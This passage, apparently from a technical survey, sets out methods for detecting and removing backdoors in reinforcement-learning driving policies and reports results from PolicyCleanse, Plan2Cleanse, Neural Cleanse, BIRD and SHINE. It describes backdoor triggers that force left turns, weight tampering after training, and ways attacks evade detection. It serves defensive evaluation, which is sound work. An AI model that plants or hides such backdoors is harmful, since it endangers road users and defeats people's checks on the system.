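A related method gives every record a score instead of dividing the records into groups. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) writes the score as:

sⱼ = (hⱼ − h̄)ᵀ v₁

Here hⱼ is the list of activations for record j, h̄ is the average over all records with the same label, and v₁ is the direction in which the activations vary most. The score is the record's distance from the average along that direction. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), the defender removes the records with the highest scores and retrains the network.

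The method works only if the altered records make v₁ point towards them. Under the same assumptions as before, 25 altered records in 100,000 add 0.00025D² to the variance, so D would have to exceed about 63σ. With 10% of records altered, a D of 3.3σ would be enough.

*BAFFLE* tested both methods on its own datasets, where 10% of the records were tampered with. The table shows how activation clustering performed in the driving task for each learning algorithm. Precision is the share of flagged records that were tampered with, and recall is the share of tampered records that the method flagged.

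| Learning algorithm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 100% | 100% |
| TD3+BC | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| IQL | 89.3% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 52.3% | 100% |
| SAC-off | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| PLAS-P | 7.7% | 34.0% |
| AWAC, BCQ and BEAR | 0% | 0% |

Clustering therefore detected the tampering in one network and missed it in another. An evaluator can train several networks on the suspect data with different algorithms and cluster the activations of each, but no algorithm was reliable across tasks. With CQL, clustering was perfect in the driving task but found none of the tampered records for the simulated robot Half-Cheetah. *BAFFLE* suggests that detection worked better in the driving task because its trigger, a white patch, differed sharply from the surrounding pixels.

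Spectral signatures did poorly in the three robot tasks, with an average precision between 6.9% and 19.0%. Their precision was this low even though the researchers set the limit on flagged records at 1.2 times the true number of tampered records, a number that a real evaluator wouldn't know.

Both methods need the altered records. Kiourti and colleagues point out that a defender cannot get them if the attacker controlled the training, so neither method protects a buyer who receives only a finished policy.

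### Two defences applied during training

A developer who suspects the data but cannot find the tampered records might try to weaken their effect. Chen and colleagues tested two ways to do this on agents whose trigger was two cars passing at once. The first, trajectory smoothing, blends each recorded action with those just before and after it to soften sudden manoeuvres. The second, DP-SGD, limits how far any unusually large update can move the policy network's weights and adds random noise to the updates.

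The table shows how often the agents failed to reach their destination on the easy maps when the trigger was present.

| Target action | No defence | Trajectory smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Sudden left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Results were similar on the harder maps. Smoothing cut the failure rate for sudden braking to between 24% and 31%, but every agent trained to turn left still failed. On the easy maps, smoothing raised the left-turning agent's return from 7 to 67, so the car got further before it failed.

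Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing copes badly with a left turn because the turn combines steering and speed. Another possible reason is that smoothing spreads out the steering without reducing the total. If it averages three steps equally, a steering sequence of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, which still adds up to 3. The turn starts more gently, but the car may leave its lane anyway, whereas a car that brakes more gently can still reach its destination.

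Chen and colleagues think DP-SGD failed because the tampered records did not produce unusually large updates for it to limit. The policy learned the left turn from many updates of ordinary size.

A policy can still contain a backdoor even if the data, rewards and simulator all pass these checks, because an attacker can also alter its weights after training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* demonstrated such an attack without using any training data.

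## Testing the policy by driving it with and without candidate patterns

A driving test examines the finished policy, so it can expose even a backdoor added to the weights after training. The evaluator needs only a working copy of the policy and a simulator from an independent source. But the test can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears, and in ordinary test driving that happens only by chance.

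### Why ordinary test driving is not enough

Suppose that the trigger appears in a fraction q of scenes and that the scenes are independent. The chance that n scenes all lack the trigger is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the tester needs:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

A trigger that appears in one scene in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 scenes to find, and one that appears in one scene in a million takes about three million. The number is higher if the policy responds to only some of its triggers. At a response rate of 21.3%, the lowest that Huang and colleagues measured with PPO on their small robot, finding the one-in-a-million trigger would take about 14 million scenes.

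Engineers who validate driving systems use the same arithmetic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the required test distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that exceeds it. When α is 0.05, −ln(α) is about 3, so a tester has to drive about three million kilometres without an incident to show that a car behaves hazardously less than once per million kilometres.

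This calculation assumes that the test resembles later use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes test mileage as a random sample of the situations a vehicle will meet in operation. An attacker can change those situations after the test. If the pattern is still only a file on the attacker's computer during testing, q is zero and no amount of driving will reveal the trigger.

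Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such a bug normally does little for safety. A backdoor can look just as rare in test driving, but anyone who knows the trigger can set it off the next day, so its frequency in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its danger.

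### The paired test

The alternative is to put candidate triggers into the scenes deliberately. Candidates can come from suspicious features in the training records, from objects common in the operating area, or from a list of things that someone could easily stage. The test then runs in this order:

1. Collect scenes of three kinds: those where a left turn is right, because the route goes left and the road is clear; those where it is pointless, because the route goes straight on and the road to the left is empty; and those where it is dangerous, because an oncoming car is close.
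2. Run each scene with and without the candidate pattern. Keep the traffic, weather, starting speed and random seed the same.
3. Compare the first actions the policy takes once the pattern is in view.
4. Let both runs continue and compare the outcomes, such as collisions, lane departures and the closest distance to another vehicle.
5. Repeat the test with a clean policy, and with harmless patterns of the same size and brightness in the same place.

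Scenes where turning is dangerous show whether the pattern makes the car turn despite the traffic. Scenes where turning is pointless can reveal a weaker backdoor, such as one planted with a small fixed bonus, which forces a turn only where turning loses little reward. Scenes where a left turn is correct help to show whether the pattern just confuses the policy. If the pattern also stops the car from turning left there, it probably disrupts the car's driving in general.

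Comparing the policy's first action with and without the pattern shows the pattern's effect most clearly, because the two runs are otherwise still identical. It also takes little compute, since the tester can paste the pattern into a recorded observation and query the policy once. But a single left command may move the car only a few centimetres, so the tester also needs a closed-loop run to see whether the policy keeps turning and what, if anything, the car hits.

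Some policies receive several past images at once. The robots that Rathbun and colleagues tested, for example, received a stack of eight depth images at every step. A pattern pasted into the newest image changes only one of the eight, so the tester should also compare the actions after the pattern has entered all of them.

The Intersection crash described earlier came from a small paired test on real hardware. Without the foam plus sign, the backdoored robot crossed safely whether the other robot drove straight across or turned right. With the sign in view, it accelerated forward and almost never steered, according to its recorded speeds.

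### Measuring how far the pattern overrides the traffic

A sound policy turns left often when the turn is right and almost never when it is dangerous. Let G be the difference between the two rates:

G = (share of left turns where turning is right) − (share where it is dangerous)

A simple measure of context-insensitivity is the proportion of this difference that disappears when the pattern is present:

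C = 1 − G(with pattern) / G(without pattern)

If C is close to 0, the traffic matters as much as before. If C is close to 1, the policy turns left about equally often whether or not a car is coming. The table gives invented results for 100 scenes of each kind.

| Policy and pattern | Left turns where right | Left turns where pointless | Left turns where dangerous | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect policy, no pattern | 96 | 2 | 0 | – |
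| Suspect policy, candidate A | 99 | 95 | 93 | 0.94 |
| Suspect policy, candidate B | 98 | 60 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Suspect policy, harmless pattern | 95 | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean policy, no pattern | 97 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Clean policy, candidate A | 94 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |

For candidate A, G falls from 0.96 to 0.06, so C is 1 − 0.06/0.96, or 0.94. The clean policy hardly reacts to the same pattern. These results would be strong evidence of a backdoor that ignores traffic.

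Candidate B has a C of only 0.01, yet it causes 60 pointless turns where the policy normally makes two. C stays low because the policy still gives way to oncoming cars, so the tester has to look at the separate columns to find the problem. A high C can also mislead, since a policy that brakes at the pattern in every scene has a C of 1 without making any left turns.

Running each scene with and without the pattern makes even small effects visible. If a pattern has no effect on a policy that samples its actions, a scene is as likely to switch from waiting to turning as from turning to waiting. If six scenes switch, the chance that they all switch in the same direction is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. At that rate, a tester who tries 1,000 harmless patterns could get about 30 false alarms, so any pattern that stands out needs a second test on new scenes.

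### What 300 scenes without a forced turn establish

Suppose the tester shows one pattern to the policy in 300 dangerous scenes and never sees a forced turn. If the pattern forced a turn in 1% of such scenes, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the pattern forces a turn in fewer than about 1% of such scenes.

A rate of 1% could still be serious. If 10,000 cars with the same policy met the pattern at a junction each day, up to 100 would be forced to turn. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenes.

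The bound applies only to the pattern, the kinds of scene and the version of the policy tested. A different pattern, or perhaps the same one at twice the size, needs its own 300 scenes. Zhao and colleagues point out that calculations like this assume independent trials and a constant failure probability, and that a software update can change that probability.

The 300 scenes must also differ from one another. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that counting failures without accounting for similar or redundant scenarios biases an evaluation. If a tester runs one junction 300 times and moves the oncoming car by a metre each time, the runs may provide little more evidence than a handful of scenes would. Varying the junction, lighting, approach speed and position of the pattern gives a better sample.

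The tester should fix the number of scenes in advance. If a forced turn occurs in scene 212, running another 300 scenes does not restore the original bound. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* applies the same rule to road tests, in which an incident means failure and the engineers may not extend the test to get a pass. If a backdoor is suspected, the tester should also repeat the scene with small changes to find out what caused the turn.

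A list of known candidates can be tested in a manageable amount of time. Testing 1,000 patterns in the same 300 scenes takes 300,000 runs with a pattern and only 300 without. If each run lasts 20 seconds, 100 simulators working in real time would finish in about 17 hours. Checking only the first action in each run, at a hundredth of a second per action, would take one computer 50 minutes.

### A clean policy can react too

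The clean policy and the harmless patterns are necessary because a policy that nobody has tampered with can also respond to a strange object. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021), using CarRacing, a simulated task in which the policy sees the track from above. They trained a policy normally, placed a grey rectangle of 25 by 30 pixels on the ground beside the track, and adjusted the pattern on it until the policy steered the car towards a place they had chosen.

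To find the pattern, they trained a second network to predict the next image from the current image and the car's action. This let them calculate how a change to any pixel would affect the car's path over the next 25 time steps. They then adjusted the pixels 1,000 times, each time in the direction that brought the car closer to the target. They also tested random patterns on the rectangle as a control.

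| Scene | Change in actions, random pattern | Change in actions, computed pattern | Change in return, random pattern | Change in return, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left bend | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right bend | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.7% | −32.2% |

The change in actions is the mean squared difference between the policy's actions with and without the rectangle. On the straight road, the computed pattern made the car veer right until it was partly off the track, even though nobody had planted a backdoor. A reaction to a pattern therefore does not prove tampering by itself.

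The random patterns changed the policy's actions about half as much as the computed ones on the straight road and the left bend, and about three-quarters as much on the right bend. A tester who compared only driving with and without a candidate pattern might therefore mistake the effect of any unfamiliar rectangle for a response to that particular design.

Buddareddygari and colleagues needed full knowledge of the policy's network, and they fitted the pattern to particular stretches of track. The attack weakened when they moved the rectangle away from the road and partly out of view. A pattern that forces left turns across hundreds of varied scenes is therefore harder to explain as an image computed from the policy's weights, especially if its designer never had access to the finished weights. This argument no longer applies if the evaluator found the pattern through a gradient-based search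 that used those weights.

### Searching for an event that makes the return collapse

A paired test needs a candidate trigger. If the evaluator has none, a program can search for one by trying different events in a simulator and keeping those that make the policy perform badly. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents such a search for games between two simulated humanoids or two simulated four-legged "ants". In one game, each player tries to run past the other to a goal. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent, and a backdoored humanoid falls over when it sees this sequence.

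The method trains an opponent to find the trigger. Each attempt has two phases:

1. The opponent moves for 10 steps against humanoids or 40 against ants. It earns the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed, so it gains whenever the suspect does badly.
2. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. If the total collapses or the humanoid falls, the opponent receives a bonus.

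The pause is useful because the harm takes time to develop. Guo and colleagues found that an agent whose backdoor was active kept losing reward even when its opponent stood still or moved at random. Detection improved as they lengthened the pause and was best at 50 steps. The search needs the suspect agent's rewards but not its weights, and the agent does not learn during the search.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. They repeated the search from 500 random starting conditions, because a search that fails from one start may succeed from another. The search found a trigger in every backdoored agent, from at least 11.6% of the starts for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, and never found one in a clean agent. At a success rate of 11.6% per start, an evaluator would need 25 independent starts for a 95% chance of finding a trigger.

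Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replaced the trained opponent with tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. The tree starts from one moment in the game, and each branch is a possible move by the opponent. The program follows promising branches, tries a new move, simulates what happens next and passes the score back up the tree:

Q(s, a) ← r⁻ + γ max Q(s′, a′)

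Here r⁻ is the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the maximum is taken over the next moves tried so far. Using the maximum instead of the average lets a single disastrous sequence stand out among many harmless ones. The moves are continuous, so the program cannot list them all. It sometimes picks a new move at random and otherwise picks one close to the best move found so far.

The *Plan2Cleanse* experiments also covered a simulated mobile network, in which a malicious phone sends signal measurements that make the controller disconnect other users. The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

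| Task | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Tree search did much better in most of the tasks and found no triggers in clean agents. In the ant task, *PolicyCleanse* did hardly better than an opponent moving at random, which makes that task a weak test and suggests that some backdoors are evidently easy to set off by accident.

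*Plan2Cleanse* also needed fewer simulation steps than *PolicyCleanse* to find a trigger, averaging 46 versus 765 for humanoids and 384 versus 1,296 for ants. However, tree search cannot cover every possible sequence, and it missed more than a quarter of the triggers that rarely worked. *Plan2Cleanse* recommends repeating the search from different random starts. A failed search is weaker evidence than 300 scenes in which a known pattern does not force a turn, because the evaluator cannot tell whether the search ever tried the trigger.

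### Working backwards from a suspicious image

If a car has already made an unexplained left turn, the evaluator can reverse the paired test by removing parts of the recorded image. *Plan2Cleanse* includes a version of this for Atari games. The method divides each image into 49 squares, fills in one square at a time from its surroundings and checks whether the agent's action changes. If exactly one square changes the action, the method counts a vote for that square.

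The researchers tested four trigger patterns, each on 1,000 images, about a tenth of which contained the trigger. Between 15 and 64 images per pattern produced a vote, and 70% to 94% of the votes went to the square that contained the trigger. With a clean agent, only 18 images produced a vote, and no square received more than nine votes.

On driving images, the method should work best in dangerous scenes, where hiding the pattern would make the policy wait. On a clear road, the policy might turn left even with the pattern hidden. A pattern that covers several squares could escape detection, because the part still visible might be enough to force the turn. The method also needs images that contain the trigger, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for checking a new policy.

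SHINE, a defence that also hides parts of the input to isolate a trigger, may be less dependable than its published results suggest. *Plan2Cleanse* reports a failed attempt to reproduce those results, despite using SHINE's official code for Atari and exchanging several emails with its first author.

### From two-player games to traffic

Neither *PolicyCleanse* nor *Plan2Cleanse* reports a test on a driving policy. The most important change for traffic would be to the score used in the search. In a two-player game, the opponent is supposed to make the other player lose, but on a road, a search that rewards any fall in return would soon arrive at ramming the car, which would lower a clean policy's return just as much.

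The search should therefore allow only movements that a competent driver could handle, and it should subtract the effect on a clean policy:

score = (suspect policy's loss of return) − (clean policy's loss of return)

The MetaDrive agent lost 360 points of return when two cars passed it at once. If a clean agent lost 10 points in the same situation (a figure invented for this example), the score would be 350. If a third car rammed both agents and each lost 360 points, the score would be 0.

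Return is also an unreliable signal of a triggered left turn, because if the road is clear, the car may turn, rejoin its route and lose little return. The search should give credit for the turn itself whenever the clean policy would have driven straight on or waited. It should also start from scenes with oncoming traffic, so that a forced turn has visible consequences.

Traffic also has more participants. If one car can choose among five manoeuvres at each of ten steps, it has about 10 million possible sequences. Two cars together have about 95 trillion. Searching over whole manoeuvres, such as "overtake on the left" or "brake ahead", would reduce these numbers considerably, but it could miss a trigger that depends on exact timing. For printed patterns and objects, the search must also cover design, size and position, and the simulator must render them realistically. Tree search also requires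 a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and continue differently.

### Why near misses make the search hard

Both search methods depend on part of the trigger having some effect. If one passing car already makes the policy drive a little worse, the program can keep that car and try adding another. A policy whose training included counterexamples may drive no worse when only part of the trigger is present.

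A search can find a trigger much faster if partly correct patterns also lower the return. Suppose a trigger has four features, such as the side, distance, speed and timing of a passing car, and each has ten possible settings. If every correct setting lowers the return slightly, the search can adjust one feature at a time and needs at most 40 trials. If only the complete combination has any effect, it may need 10,000.

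In Chen and colleagues' MetaDrive experiments, counterexamples removed most of this signal. Across all the maps, the failure rate in near-miss traffic fell from 78–100% to 0–13%. On the easy maps, the agent's average return in near-miss traffic for the two-car trigger rose from about 9 to 368, close to the 377 it earned in ordinary traffic.

The remaining near-miss failures on the harder maps are little help either, because the backdoored agents failed more often in ordinary traffic with no trigger (15% to 33% of drives) than in the near misses. A search for drops in return would have no basis for ranking one passing car above an empty road.

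The backdoored agents in the *Plan2Cleanse* games and mobile network trained on 2,000 normal and 500 tampered episodes. The high detection rates for those agents may not carry over to a policy that also trained on deliberate near misses. For such a policy, an evaluator should start the search from complete manoeuvres by two or more cars instead of building them up from single movements.

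## Reconstructing the pattern from the trained policy

An evaluator who has the policy's weights can search for the trigger directly, by calculating how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of a left turn and using the results to build a patch that forces the turn in almost every scene. Researchers call this trigger reconstruction. It needs no training records and, unlike a search by simulated driving, no closed-loop runs. A large enough patch can force the turn in almost any policy, backdoored or not, so the evidence of a backdoor is that a very small patch is enough.

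### The search for the smallest patch

The method comes from image classification. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Making a clean network give every image the same label normally takes a large change, but in a backdoored network a change the size of the trigger is enough. For a driving policy that chooses from a list of actions, the search works like this:

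1. Pick an action, such as turning left, and collect many scenes in which the policy does something else.
2. Put the same trial patch on every scene.
3. Measure how improbable the action still is and how much of the image the patch covers.
4. Adjust the patch slightly in the direction that reduces both, and repeat until the policy takes the action in more than 99% of the scenes.
5. Do the same for every other action.

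In the notation used earlier, the search looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise:

ℓ(a, π(s̃)) + λ|m|, where s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

The term ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy takes action a, averaged over the scenes. The size |m| is the sum of the mask values, which range from 0 to 1 so that the program can fade pixels in and out. The weight λ sets the penalty for each pixel, and the program adjusts it during the search to keep the success rate above 99%.

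Suppose λ is 0.01. A 14-pixel patch that leaves the probability of a left turn at 2% scores 3.91 + 0.14 = 4.05. A 14-pixel patch that raises the probability to 99% scores 0.01 + 0.14 = 0.15, and a 118-pixel patch with the same effect scores 1.19. The search therefore selects the second patch, which has the lowest score.

### An example with four steering actions

The search produces one patch size per action, and the evaluator then has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of an action is:

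index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the patch sizes follow a bell curve. A patch with an index above 2 counts as an outlier, but only unusually small patches suggest a backdoor.

The table gives invented patch sizes, in pixels, for three policies with four actions each.

| Action | Policy A, backdoored | Policy B, clean | Policy C, backdoored |
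|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 14 | 80 | 14 |
| Right | 131 | 131 | 240 |
| Straight | 118 | 118 | 60 |
| Stop | 109 | 109 | 150 |
| Anomaly index for left | 6.1 | 2.05 | 0.9 |

For policy A, the median size is 113.5. The distances from it are 99.5, 17.5, 4.5 and 4.5, so the MAD is 11. The index for left is 99.5 / 16.3, or 6.1, so the rule correctly flags the left turn.

The rule misclassifies the other two policies. It flags policy B, whose left-turn patch is only somewhat smaller than the other three, because those three happen to be close in size. It clears policy C, which needs just 14 pixels for a left turn, because its other three patch sizes are so spread out. Four numbers are too few to estimate normal variation reliably. It would be better to compare the left-turn patch with those of several clean policies, if the evaluator can train them.

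### Results on traffic signs

The *Neural Cleanse* experiment closest to driving used a network that recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign in 32-by-32-pixel images. The trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and it produced the attacker's chosen label 97.4% of the time. The search found a patch in the same place. Its size was 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger, and the outlier rule flagged only the attacker's label.

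The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks for digits, signs and faces, and below 2 for all six matching clean networks. But the method also flagged labels that the backdoor did not target in two of the backdoored networks, including 23 in one that recognised 1,283 faces.

The reconstructed patch does not always resemble the trigger. In two face-recognition networks backdoored with a different attack, the search found patches that activated the backdoor even though they were less than a fifth the size of the real triggers and in other parts of the image. An evaluator should therefore test a reconstructed patch, but not assume that a trigger on the road would look the same.

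Large triggers are harder to detect. On the traffic signs, the index fell below 2 once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits, which have ten labels, and 39% for faces, which have 1,283. Wang and colleagues explain that networks with more labels tend to need larger patches for the labels without a backdoor, so a large trigger can still be detected. For a policy with four actions, the limit may be much lower.

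The reconstructed patch can also help remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the sign network on a tenth of the original training data, adding the patch to a fifth of those images and labelling every image correctly. The trigger's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. The same retraining without the patch left the trigger's success rate at 95.7%.

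### What *TrojDRL* found

Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on two of their Breakout policies, using the game's four actions in place of labels. One policy always took the same target action when the grey square appeared. For this policy, the search produced a patch close to the real trigger, and they accept that a defender could claim to have detected the trigger by looking at this patch.

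The trigger made the other policy act at random. The search produced four different patches, one per action, and none matched the square. This makes sense, because a trigger that leads to all four actions about equally often can't push any one above 99%.

Later summaries sometimes overlook this distinction. Ashcraft and colleagues, for example, write that Neural Cleanse fails on the *TrojDRL* models. *TrojDRL* encourages this reading by stating elsewhere that existing defences fail to identify its backdoors, but in its experiment Neural Cleanse succeeded in one case and failed in another. A policy that always turns left at a pattern resembles the successful case, because it has one target action and the trigger is meant to work in every scene.

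The success is still weak evidence. It concerns one policy, and Kiourti and colleagues judged the match by eye, without reporting an anomaly index or a comparison with a clean policy. *SHINE* later measured how closely reconstructed triggers matched the real ones, mainly for backdoors with a fixed target action, using a score where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
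|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.217 |
| FeatureRE, a newer method for classifiers | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| SHINE | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

A backdoor can be detected even when the recovered pattern matches the trigger poorly. In one of the face networks, Neural Cleanse recovered a patch less than a third the size of the trigger and still flagged the right label. But the scores suggest that an evaluator shouldn't rely on recognising the trigger by eye.

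### BIRD: searching for what the policy values

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, designed a search specifically for reinforcement learning. It doesn't go through the actions one by one. Instead it uses the critic's value estimates. If an attacker paid large rewards in triggered states, the critic should have learned to value those states highly. The search therefore looks for a change Δ to the input that raises the policy's own estimate of its return. In simplified form, it maximises:

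average over s of V(s + Δ) − λ₁ × size(Δ) − λ₂ × roughness(Δ)

The size is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. The roughness is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours a compact patch over scattered dots.

A clean policy can have such a change too, but there it should either help the agent or do little. BIRD therefore runs the policy in a clean simulator with and without the reconstructed trigger and computes:

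φ = (return with the trigger − return without it) / largest possible difference in return

The method reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. The evaluator needs the policy, its critic and a clean simulator, but no training data.

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on Atari games, games between two simulated humanoids or animals, and team battles. For each of nine attacks, they used five backdoored and five clean policies. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors found.

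| Task | F1, drop in return | F1, size of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| Team battle (COMA) | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

Five correct alarms and one false alarm would produce the Qbert score. The 0.667 for You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, is the same score a method would get by calling all ten policies backdoored. The drop in return was still a better signal than trigger size in all three tasks, even though the researchers tuned the size threshold to give its best result.

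Neural Cleanse did poorly in this study, but the Atari comparison in the main paper used triggers that cause random actions, which put it at a disadvantage. These triggers probably suit BIRD, because the attacker rewards every action in a triggered state, which raises the state's value.

To repair the policy, BIRD adds the reconstructed trigger to the input, resets the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero, and retrains the policy with unpoisoned rewards. A penalty keeps the policy's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

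| Game | Unrepaired, no trigger | Unrepaired, trigger | Clean fine-tuning, trigger | BIRD, trigger | BIRD, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 10.6 | 269 | 320 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,389 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 | 1,741 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left these backdoors almost intact, as it did in *BAFFLE*. The repair worked only if the neurons were reset. Without that step, the Qbert policy scored 0 under the trigger, apparently because retraining covered only the reconstructed trigger, which differed from the real one.

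BIRD's central assumption doesn't hold for every attack. Under *SleeperNets*, a triggered state is worth at most 1, whereas waiting without the pattern is worth 49.5 in the earlier truck example. Adding the trigger would lower the critic's estimate, so a search for higher values would move away from it. This follows from the formulas, not from measurements, but it suggests that a clean BIRD result doesn't rule out attacks that cancel future rewards.

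A tester may also lack the critic that was trained with the policy. A vehicle needs only the policy to drive, so a supplier may never deliver the critic, or may deliver one from a clean training run. Chen and colleagues recognise the risk of a substituted critic and discuss how to extend BIRD to that case.

### SHINE: working from failures

SHINE learns a probability of keeping each input feature visible, and uses it to decide which parts of a recorded failure to hide. It then averages the visible features over the suspicious moments to obtain the trigger. The method only has to keep the action the same, so it works for continuous steering as well as for a list of actions.

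Yuan and colleagues needed few recordings to reconstruct the trigger. With 20 failed and 180 successful games of Pong, the reconstruction's match with the real trigger was 0.978, compared with 0.998 with five times as many games. They then retrained the agents in the same environment, where the trigger still appeared occasionally. The average Breakout score there rose from 16.4 to 28.6, and the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass from 17.9% to 48.2%. Performance without the trigger stayed about the same or improved.

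Yuan and colleagues chose this approach because a clean environment can be hard to obtain, for example for self-driving cars. SHINE, which they call a "postmortem" defence, works only after the trigger has caused failures. It also doesn't determine whether a policy has a backdoor, since they intend users to apply it to any agent, clean or not. For a buyer, SHINE is therefore most useful after a simulator test or a road incident has produced unexplained left turns.

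### Later comparisons

*Plan2Cleanse* could not reproduce SHINE's published results. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports much better results for SHINE, but some of the figures in its table are probably earlier published results converted to new units, not an independent re-test. On Breakout without the trigger, the agent repaired by SHINE scored 1.135 times as much as the unrepaired one, exactly the ratio in the *SHINE* paper. The ratios for Neural Cleanse (0.567) and BIRD (1.074) also match the earlier papers to three decimal places, although the scores themselves are on a different scale. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely.

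*BehaviorGuard* also covers attacks that the original papers did not. The table shows how far performance under the trigger recovered after repair, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means the level of a clean policy.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.883 | 1.074 |
| Altered rewards kept within limits | 0.641 | 0.722 |
| Patch that moves around the four corners of the image in four steps | 0.737 | 0.875 |
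| Sequence of actions by teammates | 0.817 | 0.840 |

Both methods did worse on the newer attacks. The weakest results came when rewards were kept within limits, as they often are in training. These figures measure repair, not detection, and come from a paper that proposes a rival defence.

### Continuous steering and sensitive spots

Neural Cleanse compares a policy's possible actions, but many driving policies output a continuous steering angle instead of choosing from a list. An evaluator could divide the range into bands, such as hard left, slight left, straight, slight right and hard right, and search for a patch that moves the steering into each. The patch sizes would not be directly comparable across bands, because a hard turn normally takes a bigger change to the image than a slight one. It would be fairest to compare hard left with hard right, or each band with the same band in clean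 policies. None of the papers on the three methods reports testing this adaptation.

A small change to the image can also have a large effect on a clean policy. A few red pixels in the right place may look enough like a traffic light to make it stop. If forcing a stop takes 20 pixels in a clean policy and forcing the other three actions takes 118, 120 and 131, the anomaly index for "stop" is about 10, and the rule would flag a normal response to red lights. A patch that resembles a blue sign with a white arrow could have the same effect for a left turn.

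To distinguish such spots from a backdoor, the evaluator should also run the full search on clean policies. Testing them only with the suspect policy's patch would be unfair, because the search fitted that patch to the suspect policy's weights. If forcing a left turn takes about 100 pixels on the clean policies and 14 on the suspect policy, a backdoor is a likely explanation. The evaluator should then run the paired test with the suspect policy's patch on scenes that the search didn't use.

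### Triggers that are not small patches

A fixed mask covers the same pixels in every scene, but a real poster moves around in the camera image. *BIRD* and *SHINE* both report that attacks with moving triggers worked badly. In *SHINE*'s tests on Pong, a trigger that changed position cut the agent's score by only 30.3% with a fixed target action and 1.2% with random actions. Driving agents could still be vulnerable, because Huang and colleagues' printed patch usually worked on a moving robot. A search for real patterns should therefore place its trial patch at a different position, size and angle in each scene.

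Some triggers are not patches. The rescaled observations in Ashcraft and colleagues' grid world, for example, would require a mask over the entire input. *SHINE* discards any reconstructed patch above a size limit, such as 5% of the input, so it would reject the correct mask.

*PolicyGuard* distinguishes triggers that someone adds directly to the observation from those that arise when two agents interact, such as the movements of other vehicles. When two cars pass the MetaDrive agent, many of its 259 input numbers change together over several time steps. A search that adjusts each number freely might find a small change that forces the turn but that no possible traffic could produce. Searching by simulated driving is more reliable for movement triggers, because it tests only inputs that the simulator can produce.

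A backdoor may also work in only some scenes. If a pattern forces a left turn on an empty road but not in front of a truck, no small patch will reach the 99% target over a mixed set of scenes. Wang and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each pair of original and target labels, which detected such a backdoor in a digit classifier. For a driving policy, this would mean separate searches for scenes in which it waits, goes straight or turns right.

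One search may also find only one of several triggers. Wang and colleagues backdoored the sign network with nine triggers, white squares in different positions that all led to the same label. One round of searching and retraining found and removed one trigger, and it took three rounds to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. An attacker can also design triggers to resist reconstruction.

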